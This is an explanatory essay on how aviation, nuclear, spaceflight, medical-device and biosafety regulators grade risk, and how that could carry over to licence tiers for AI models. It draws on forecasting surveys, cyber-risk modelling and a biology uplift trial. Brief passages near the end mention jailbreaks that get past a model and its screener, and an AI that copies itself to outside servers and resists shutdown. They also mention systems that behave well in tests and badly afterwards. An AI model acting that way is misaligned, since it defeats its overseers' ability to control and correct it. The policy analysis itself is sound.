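The strictest numerical safety standard in civil aviation is based on an accident record, a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept it because aircraft certified under it have proved acceptably safe.

A manufacturer would have to fly about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to be 95% confident of the figure, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts instead. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation doesn't hold if one fault can disable both. The rule therefore generally forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, even if the failure is very unlikely. The FAA also won't accept a low calculated probability by itself if experience indicates that the failure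 can happen.

The FAA doesn't quantify every risk. It considers pilots' errors infeasible to quantify. Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers follow documented procedures for writing and checking it, and these are more rigorous the worse a malfunction would be. Emergency evacuations vary so much that nobody can work out how likely some cabin safety equipment is to fail when passengers need it, so the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for that equipment.

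### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The operator must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the site is safe at every stage of its life.

The limits come from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which recommended in 1986 that officials publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which compared industrial risks with familiar ones. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed workers in industries such as mining, and about 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home. HSE uses "tolerate" to mean living with a risk for the sake of some benefit while expecting someone to keep it under review and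 reduce it where possible.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the existing limits on yearly risk. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either. The total risk from all accidents at a site that could kill 100 or more people is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million.

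The operator must also reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It has to take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives no formula for "grossly", but starts from evidence to the Sizewell inquiry that suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. Suppose a filter costs £4 million and would prevent £1 million of expected harm. Under the Hand formula, a company wouldn't be negligent if it did without the filter, but with a factor of 10, the operator has to install it.

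The duty applies at every level of risk, including above the upper limit and below the lower one. Most of the limits have no legal force, and inspectors mainly use them to decide where to spend their time. If a risk is above the upper limit, ONR considers closing the site or restricting its work, unless the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk quickly and has a plan to reduce it later. If a risk is below the lower limit, inspectors only check that the estimate is credible. The 2026 draft renames the lower limit from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" and adds that inspectors shouldn't treat it as a target.

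British politicians are now arguing about who should set these numbers. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the tolerable level of risk. Ministers have since told Parliament they will convene an independent panel to review the framework. ONR's consultation closed on 18 September, and its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date for the final version. There is a good case for ministers setting the limit, since it is a judgement about which risks people should have to bear, but their wish to see the power stations built could bias that judgement.

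### Expected casualties

American launch licensing comes closest to limiting expected harm directly. The operator estimates how many people a launch can be expected to kill or seriously injure. Under federal rules that took effect in 2021, this number must not exceed 0.0001 for the public as a whole, or one casualty in 10,000 launches.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new rocket has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and that a failure over the ocean would hurt an average of 0.0005 people. The expected number of people hurt per launch is 0.00005, half the limit of 0.0001, so the rocket is allowed to fly despite its high chance of failure. If the same rocket flew over a city, where a failure would hurt an average of five people, the expected number would be 0.5, which is 5,000 times the limit. The operator can meet the limit by building a more reliable rocket or by keeping people out of its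 way.

The rules add a separate test for severity. If a reasonably foreseeable failure would be expected to cause more than 0.01 casualties in areas that the operator doesn't control, the rocket needs a highly reliable system for ending the flight, however unlikely the failure is. This makes it less likely that an operator will be excused from preparing for a disaster because of a very low probability estimate, which may be wrong.

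British launch licensing leaves more to officials' judgement. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, officials ask whether the risk is both as low as reasonably practicable and acceptable. To decide what is acceptable, they consider policy goals, legal principles, comparisons with other industries and public concern.

### Grading by category

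The US Food and Drug Administration puts elastic bandages in class I, infusion pumps in class II and pacemakers in class III. Officials choose the class based on what the device is for, how badly it could hurt someone and which controls would make it reasonably safe, without calculating how likely a particular device is to kill its user. A device unlike anything already on sale goes into class III by default, though its maker can ask for a lower class. Full approval for class III resembles drug approval, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed as a model for AI.

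Most class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Small differences can add up over a long series of comparisons. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

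Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that involved a risk of death or serious injury, and found that 71% concerned devices cleared by similarity and 19% concerned devices with full approval. Far more devices are cleared by similarity, so they could account for most recalls even if each one were less likely to be recalled. Dubin and colleagues (2021) compared recall rates for devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017, and found that companies recalled 10.7% of the 28,246 devices cleared by similarity and 27.1% of the 310 with full approval.

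The second comparison doesn't prove that full approval makes devices worse, because a pacemaker is more dangerous than most class II devices and doctors watch it more closely. Neither study can show how many recalls a stricter review would have prevented. Comparisons within the similarity route are more useful. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices cleared by comparison with one that had undergone the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely to undergo such a recall as other devices cleared through that route. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, it is hard to defend letting a company use a product with a known serious fault as the safety standard for a new one.

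The FAA also accepts arguments from similarity, but under tighter conditions. For a complex system whose failure could be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that the system is closely similar to an older one in design and use, and that the older system meets the current rule. The manufacturer normally needs the older system's full design data to do this.

American laboratories handle microbes at four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describe in a joint manual. At level 1, students can handle harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench. At level 4, researchers who work with Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets. The level depends partly on the task, since growing a large quantity of a virus or spraying it into the air is more dangerous than testing a small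 sample.

The manual is advisory, although funding agencies often require laboratories to follow it. The licence comes from a separate law on "select agents", a list of organisms and toxins that could do severe harm. A laboratory must register before it can possess one, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. For the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, such as Ebola and anthrax, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff are trustworthy and keep monitoring them. The biosafety levels mainly deal with accidents, while the select-agent rules deal mostly with theft and misuse. Neither requires an estimate of how many people want to use an agent as a weapon. The weakness of a list is that it covers only known dangers, so the virus that causes COVID-19 wasn't on it in early 2020.

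**Young drivers.** Under graduated driver licensing, a teenager first drives with an adult, then alone with restrictions, and finally with no restrictions. In California, a driver under 18 must hold a learner's permit for six months and complete 50 hours of supervised practice before driving alone. For the next year, the teenager generally may not drive late at night or carry passengers under 20 without supervision. States chose restrictions like these because crash records show that new drivers have more accidents at night and with friends in the car.

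This system has some of the best outcome evidence of the six. A Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) compared crash rates before and after states and countries introduced it. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% for all crashes (range 8% to 27%) and 21% for crashes with injuries. The results consistently showed a fall, but the studies weren't randomised, so other changes in road safety may explain part of it.

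Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) studied fatal crashes in the United States over more than 20 years. Compared with having no graduated driver licensing programme, strong programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds, with no clear change for ages 16 to 19 combined. A plausible explanation is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied in most states, and then began driving with no practice. A regulator that measured crashes only in the age group it restricted would have overestimated the benefit.

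### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A 2019 review by the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. During development, Boeing had also changed the software so that it could move the tail about four times as far as first planned. *The Seattle Times* reported that the safety assessment sent to the FAA still gave the old figure.

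The rules allow a "major" failure once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. They also allow a single fault to cause it. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, a design that the single-failure rule would have excluded if Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic. The lower classification also required a less thorough analysis, which made it less likely that anyone would discover the mistake.

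The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. This was sensible because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than officials did, and flying had become extremely safe under the same arrangement. But Boeing also had commercial reasons to keep the MAX as much like older 737s as possible, since airlines could then avoid expensive pilot training. According to a 2020 House committee report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of the MCAS flight-control software in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

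A better estimate did not immediately solve the problem either. After the first crash, an FAA analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Congress responded with a law in 2020. The FAA's current guidance follows that law and emphasises that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. The manufacturer still proposes each failure's severity class. Officials could hardly classify thousands of failures themselves, but they can check the few whose classification matters most, particularly when a design changes late or a safety argument depends on someone reacting in time.

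### What carries over to AI

The numerical limits in these systems are the hardest part to apply to AI. The British officials who worked on Concorde knew roughly how often airliners crashed and why, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. An AI model may also gain capabilities after its assessment, whereas an airliner keeps its approved design unless the manufacturer has a change assessed. Engineers can also make a much more complete list of the ways a hydraulic pump can fail than of the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model.

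Deliberate misuse would be hard to quantify even with a long accident record. ONR uses numerical estimates for nuclear accidents but not for sabotage or theft, because an "intelligent adversary" plans around the defences. For security, it relies on the government's view of the threat, the attractiveness and vulnerability of possible targets, and the harm an attack could do. Much of the concern about AI involves criminals or terrorists, so an AI regulator that set a precise yearly limit on the risk of misuse would be applying the nuclear approach to accidents where the approach to security fits better.

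The select-agent rules are a closer precedent for misuse. A regulator could put a model in a strict tier because it can help someone build a weapon, without first estimating how many people would try. ONR's draft principles support a similar approach for accidents, since they allow inspectors to concentrate primarily on the hazard where it is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. AI models are harder to grade this way than anthrax, which is the same organism in every laboratory and has effects that doctors know. Each new model needs its own tests, which may miss some of what it can do.

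In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that a regulator or company first set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, then work out which capabilities would probably push risk above it and which safeguards would bring it back down. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on whether a model had those capabilities. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle a decision alone, and warn that a limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The 737 MAX case suggests that a company that ran all its own tests could similarly place its model in too low a capability tier.

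Several features of existing licensing systems don't require an estimate of probability. A regulator could copy the FAA's rule against single failures by requiring at least two independent safeguards on any capability that could cause a catastrophe. It would have to check that the safeguards were independent. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a copy of the same model to screen its answers, one cleverly worded request might defeat both. A regulator could also follow the FAA's approach to software by requiring more careful development and checking for more dangerous systems, even when nobody can calculate how often they will fail.

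The medical-device default would also be useful for AI. A model with substantially new capabilities could start in the strictest tier and stay there until its developer showed that it belonged in a lower one. A developer that claimed its new model was no more dangerous than its last one would have to test both. This default would delay some harmless models, so it makes more sense for the few models at the frontier than for every program that does something new.

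The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power. It has the advantage that operators must keep making improvements even when the exact risk is unknown. But nuclear inspectors start from good practice established over decades of operating reactors. AI companies have much less established practice, so a regulator might end up accepting whatever the leading companies already do.

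A developer could release a model in stages, much as graduated licensing gives new drivers more privileges over time, starting with vetted users and widening access if little goes wrong. Similarly, when a manufacturer lacks data on a new system, the FAA can certify it with extra safety margins and relax them later if experience in service justifies it. Staged release would work reasonably well for frequent, recoverable harms such as fraud. It would provide much less evidence about a one-in-a-million catastrophe, just as a century without an accident provides little evidence about the virus laboratory described earlier. A developer also cannot return to an earlier stage once it has published a model's weights.

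## Can an AI system's risk be estimated well enough to set its tier?

A regulator could assign an AI model to a tier based on its training compute, its capabilities or its risk. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in how dangerous they are. Capabilities are harder to measure but more closely related to risk. Ideally a graded licence would depend on the risk itself, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

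### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulators use all three measures, each for a different purpose.

A compute threshold would be a first filter. Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will need, so a regulator can identify early which models deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and its developer would have to take basic precautions, such as protecting the model against theft. But Koessler and colleagues don't think compute should settle whether a company may release a model.

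A capability threshold would trigger the more burdensome requirements. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to add safeguards before release. Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well everyone else is prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm rather than how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold stricter than the danger justifies.

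A risk threshold gives a reason for setting the capability threshold at a particular level. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and intelligence agencies think 20 groups attempt such an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000.

20 × 1/200,000 = 1/10,000

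Testers would look for the capability level at which a group's chance of success rises by that much, and the regulator would set the capability threshold there or slightly below. If the agencies later found 40 groups, the acceptable risk would stay the same but the capability threshold would become stricter.

Working backwards from risk also helps a regulator treat different dangers consistently. Without a common unit such as expected deaths, the regulator might unknowingly set a threshold for hacking that tolerates a hundred times more risk than its threshold for biology.

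The regulator would have to define the limit carefully. A limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes three years to build. A limit on marginal risk should be set in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is also unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, every company could behave recklessly and argue that it adds little to the risk the others already create.

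Koessler and colleagues distrust risk estimates partly because the relevant knowledge is divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about would-be attackers and vulnerable targets. The researchers suggest asking different assessors about different steps, to make it harder for a company to get the number it wants. One assessor might estimate the chance that a group acquires a pathogen, and another the chance that the group manages to release it.

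Since then, compute has become a less reliable filter. Caputo, Campos and colleagues note in *Risk Tiers* (2025) that specialised biology models, and models that reason at length before answering, make it harder to predict final capabilities from the resources used in training. The basic division of labour still makes sense, but companies have adopted only part of it. They have capability thresholds but mostly lack the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them.

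### What developers have put in writing

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. None of the developers stated what combination of probability and severity of harm it would accept.

Some companies gave approximate figures for severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company gave a probability, so outsiders could not tell whether they would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster or only a 1 in a million chance. The chip maker NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood,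 severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues found no apparent connection between the formula and specific ways a model might cause harm.

They found the same gap in the promises about safeguards. No policy set a measurable standard, such as requiring that jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) succeed less than 1% of the time. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as criminals becoming more skilled. Several measured their own risk relative to competitors, the practice that worried Koessler and colleagues.

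Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These totals deserve some scepticism because the evaluators work at SaferAI, which promotes numerical risk management and helped to develop the standard behind the criteria, so a company that prefers another approach will score badly. The evaluators also judged only what the policies promised, and a company may do more or less than that. Anthropic has replaced its policy since the assessment. But anyone can check whether the policies state an acceptable probability, so the main finding doesn't depend on the scoring.

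### Sorting systems by expected harm

The most detailed proposal for AI risk tiers came from a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. In the resulting June 2025 memo, Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm. A regulator might call them "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and specify in advance which safeguards each requires. The number of tiers and their boundaries would depend on how much risk society will tolerate, which Caputo and colleagues think the public and governments should decide instead of companies.

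They would use numbers wherever possible, and they consider cybersecurity the most promising place to start. The long record of past cyberattacks can serve as a baseline, and existing reporting systems would reveal many new attacks. Small harms will also probably appear before large ones, since attackers with AI should succeed against weak systems before strong ones.

A model's tier could change during training and after release. The developer would first classify the model before training, because protections against theft have to be ready when training starts. This classification would rest on a prediction of the model's capabilities from the planned compute and data. The developer would then test the model at checkpoints during training, at the end, and after adding safeguards. A model that had unexpectedly learned to write working attacks on hospital software might move up a tier at a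 checkpoint and move back down once its safeguards proved effective. It could move up again a year after release if someone published a new jailbreak or a more dangerous group of attackers appeared. The licence would therefore need to let the regulator add conditions later, though this wouldn't help much if the developer had already published the weights.

Because every estimate may be wrong, Caputo and colleagues add a safety buffer to each boundary. The buffer should be larger where measurement is less accurate, and larger in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more damage. For example, a regulator might use three tiers based on the expected deaths that a model adds each year:

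- Less than 1: no licence.
- From 1 to 10: a licence for release.
- 10 or more: a licence for training as well as release.

Suppose the regulator doubles an estimate before comparing it with the lower boundary, and multiplies it by five before comparing it with the upper one. A model estimated at 0.6 deaths would count as 1.2 and need a licence for release. A model estimated at 4 deaths would count as 20 and need both licences. A developer could get a smaller buffer by measuring its model's risk more precisely, which would give it a reason to pay for better tests. But if an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a buffer large enough to cover the error would push almost every model with any measurable risk into the top tier.

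Some harms can't sensibly be given a number. Caputo and colleagues mention damage to fundamental rights and the loss of human control over an AI system, whose possible outcomes vary enormously. For these harms they suggest basing tiers on scenarios, with the top tier corresponding to a complete scenario and lower tiers to parts of it. If the complete scenario were an AI system that copies itself to outside servers and resists every attempt to shut it down, a system that tried this in a test and failed might belong one tier lower. Such tiers are useful when a harm develops gradually, but a system could also skip the partial stages, or behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Where even scenarios don't work, regulators would base tiers on capabilities instead.

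Once a model has a tier, a regulator using a risk budget sets the acceptable level of risk, and the developer chooses safeguards to meet it. In the memo's example, a new technique for making a model refuse requests costs $500,000 and cuts by 10% the dangerous help people can extract. A developer that found a cheaper way to get the same reduction could use that instead. Alternatively, the regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this approach may be right for protections against theft.

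A risk budget is in principle more efficient than mandatory safeguards, but it only works if the regulator can check how much each safeguard reduces the risk. No developer in the evaluation by Stelling and colleagues had even set a measurable standard for its safeguards, so mandatory safeguards look like the better choice for the highest tiers, at least for now. Caputo and colleagues add that an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier regardless of its safeguards if attackers can remove or bypass them.

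They would leave benefits out of the tiers until researchers can measure them better. Nobody can say in advance how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or how to compare that benefit with deaths from terrorism. The reason is practical, but leaving benefits out means that a tier can't by itself determine whether a model should get a licence, because a risk that is too high for a toy may be acceptable for a medicine.

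### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Caputo and colleagues suggest sorting expected harms with a matrix or graph. A risk matrix is a grid with probability on one side, severity on the other, and a rating in each cell. Many companies and public agencies use one because it is quick to fill in and easy to understand.

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a grid of probability and severity can rate the smaller of two risks higher. A simple example is a matrix that divides probability at 1% a year and severity at 1,000 deaths.

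| | Up to 1,000 deaths | More than 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year or more | Medium | High |
| Less than 1% a year | Low | Medium |

One AI system has a 1.1% chance of causing 1,001 deaths, and another has a 0.9% chance of causing 100,000.

first system: 1.1% × 1,001 ≈ 11 expected deaths, rated high

second system: 0.9% × 100,000 = 900 expected deaths, rated medium

Suppose one system has a 1.1% chance of causing 1,001 deaths and a second has a 0.9% chance of causing 100,000. The expected harm from the first is about 80 times smaller, yet the matrix gives it the higher rating, because a probability boundary lies between 0.9% and 1.1% while both death tolls fall in the same severity band. The first developer could also move its system into the medium cell by lowering its estimate from 1.1% to 0.9%, and no inspector could prove the new figure wrong.

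Cox also showed that a matrix does worst when the more severe harms are less likely. Its ratings can then be less accurate than random ones. Risks from AI probably follow this pattern, since fraud is more common than engineered pandemics.

A finer grid would reduce the problem without removing it. If each row covers a tenfold range of probability and each column a tenfold range of severity, two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

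A regulator could fix this by multiplying probability by severity and comparing the result with a limit. If it had only rough estimates, it could still draw the boundaries between tiers as diagonal lines, each joining risks with the same expected harm, and tilt the lines to give catastrophes extra weight. Anyone who puts a system in the "less than 1%" row of the matrix has already estimated a probability, and the matrix then discards most of the information in that estimate. This undercuts the defense that the matrix is useful when nobody has reliable numbers. The matrix also seems poorly suited to a memo that defines tiers by expected harm.

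### Asking experts for a probability

All of these methods need numbers, and the simplest way to get a probability is to ask people who know the subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 others.

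The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. If the event killed at least 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. That would put a model with this ability in the top tier of almost any scheme.

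The experts also thought that safeguards would make a large difference. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If they are right, a tier based only on capability would overstate the danger of a well-protected model. Some of the reduction comes from the screening law, so a regulator might have to move a model to another tier if that law changed.

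Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025. That error is a reason to treat their other estimates with caution, although people can misjudge how fast AI is improving and still be right about what would follow from the improvement.

A later survey from the same institute gives a stronger reason. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a very similar outbreak in 2028. AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, but the median answer was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline. The participants and exact wording were different, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it suggests that people give higher numbers when asked to imagine a dangerous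 capability than when the capability already exists and nothing terrible has happened.

The individual estimates also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, that range implies anywhere from 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The median reasonably summarizes the group's opinion, but a company that disliked its tier could easily find a qualified expert whose estimate would put it in another.

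### Modelling cyberattacks

Breaking a risk into smaller parts can make it easier to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, calculating expected damage as the product of four factors.

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through several steps, such as gaining access to a network and then running malicious software on it, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each step. In an invented example, if 100 gangs each made ten attempts a year, succeeded 2% of the time and did $500,000 of damage per success, they would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the damage would roughly double, to about $21 million.

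Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four figures could be half or twice its true value, the estimate could be anything from a sixteenth of the true damage to 16 times as much.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI, using past attacks and reports on criminal groups. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts then estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve particular tasks from two standard hacking tests, and revised their answers after discussing them in a workshop. Each had to give 50 estimates, and only nine of the 43 people invited took part. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates in the role of five different security specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

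In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was larger for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in the tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, so the totals may be too low. For some factors it gave a more capable AI system a smaller effect than a less capable one, which makes no sense when the more capable system can do everything the other can. The humans also made mistakes. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had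 overlooked the baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions at this stage. They argue that publishing them is still useful, because experts who disagree can see which factor they disagree about. That is an advantage over just calling a model "high risk". But Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity was the field best suited to numerical tiers. If the numbers aren't yet good enough for decisions in cybersecurity, they are unlikely to be good enough for decisions about biological weapons or loss of control.

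### A laboratory trial

Another approach is to test directly how much a model helps people. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the available scientific evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological risk. Until then, most public studies with human participants had tested planning or looking up information, and the few that involved laboratory work were very small.

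Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

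The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In growing human cells, the simplest of these tasks, the AI group succeeded more often (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. However, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

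These results don't show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If their statistical model is right, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it may have helped a lot or even made success slightly less likely.

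Few people predicted this result. The median participant in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 30% and 40%. Their larger error may be partly due to chance, since there were few of them, but knowing a field doesn't seem to guarantee good estimates of how AI will change it.

The trial also casts doubt on written tests. The leading models had beaten experts on several biology benchmarks, so a capability threshold based on those scores would have put them in a stricter tier than the laboratory results seem to justify. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Attackers might be more skilled or more persistent than the participants, who had only four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model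 to examine.

Trials are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still at work, and the researchers published their results six months after the trial ended. No comparable public trial of a 2026 model seems to exist, so the result can't be used to clear the models that developers now want to release.

### From the trial to a tier

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. A developer wants to release a model that helps novices as much as the models in the trial did. If attacks became more frequent in the same proportion as success at a laboratory task, the model would change expected deaths by these amounts:

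best estimate: 10 × 1.4 − 10 = 4 more a year

low end of the interval: 10 × 0.74 − 10 = 2.6 fewer a year

high end of the interval: 10 × 2.62 − 10 = 16.2 more a year

Under the three invented tiers described earlier, the developer would need a licence for release if the best estimate is right, no licence if the low end is right, and licences for both training and release if the high end is right. The regulator can't determine which tier is correct from the best trial available.

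Moreover, the interval covers only the uncertainty about success at a laboratory task. There are good reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to attacks.

An attacker needs much more than success at one task. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and they didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. Real attackers would have to find materials and space, avoid the police, and release the pathogen effectively. If one of those steps usually stops them, better laboratory skills will lead to few extra attacks. But if AI also helps with the other steps, the effects could multiply to much more than 1.4.

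The estimate also depends on who the attackers are. The participants were novices, and a model that helps novices may do little for a trained microbiologist. If novices account for only a tenth of the baseline risk, a 1.4-fold effect on them adds 0.4 deaths a year instead of 4. The model might also raise the risk by encouraging people to try an attack they would otherwise have thought was beyond them.

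The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only part of the laboratory effect to carry over to the risk of a major outbreak. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made people five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of that risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is slightly more than a twofold increase, close to the square root of five. If the same relationship held for smaller effects, a 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory would make attacks about 1.2 times as frequent and add about 2 deaths a year.

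| Assumption | Change in expected deaths a year | Tier before any buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the trial's interval carries over fully | 2.6 fewer | No licence |
| Best estimate applies to novices only, who make up a tenth of the risk | 0.4 more | No licence |
| Best estimate carries over in part, as the forecasters expected | About 2 more | Licence for release |
| Best estimate carries over fully | 4 more | Licence for release |
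| High end of the interval carries over fully | 16.2 more | Licence for training and release |
| Best estimate carries over fully, and twice as many people try | 18 more | Licence for training and release |

Every figure in the table also depends on the baseline. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1% instead of 0.1%, all the changes would be ten times as large, and the best estimate would be well inside the top tier.

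A regulator that used the safety buffer from the earlier example would multiply the best estimate of 4 by 5 and require both licences. Requiring both is defensible if the developer wants to publish the model's weights, because a mistake would be permanent. It is harder to defend if the developer can withdraw the model, especially if the model comes with safeguards that were missing in the trial. Either way, the tier depends more on the buffer than on the evidence, as it would for nearly every other frontier model that can answer questions about biology.

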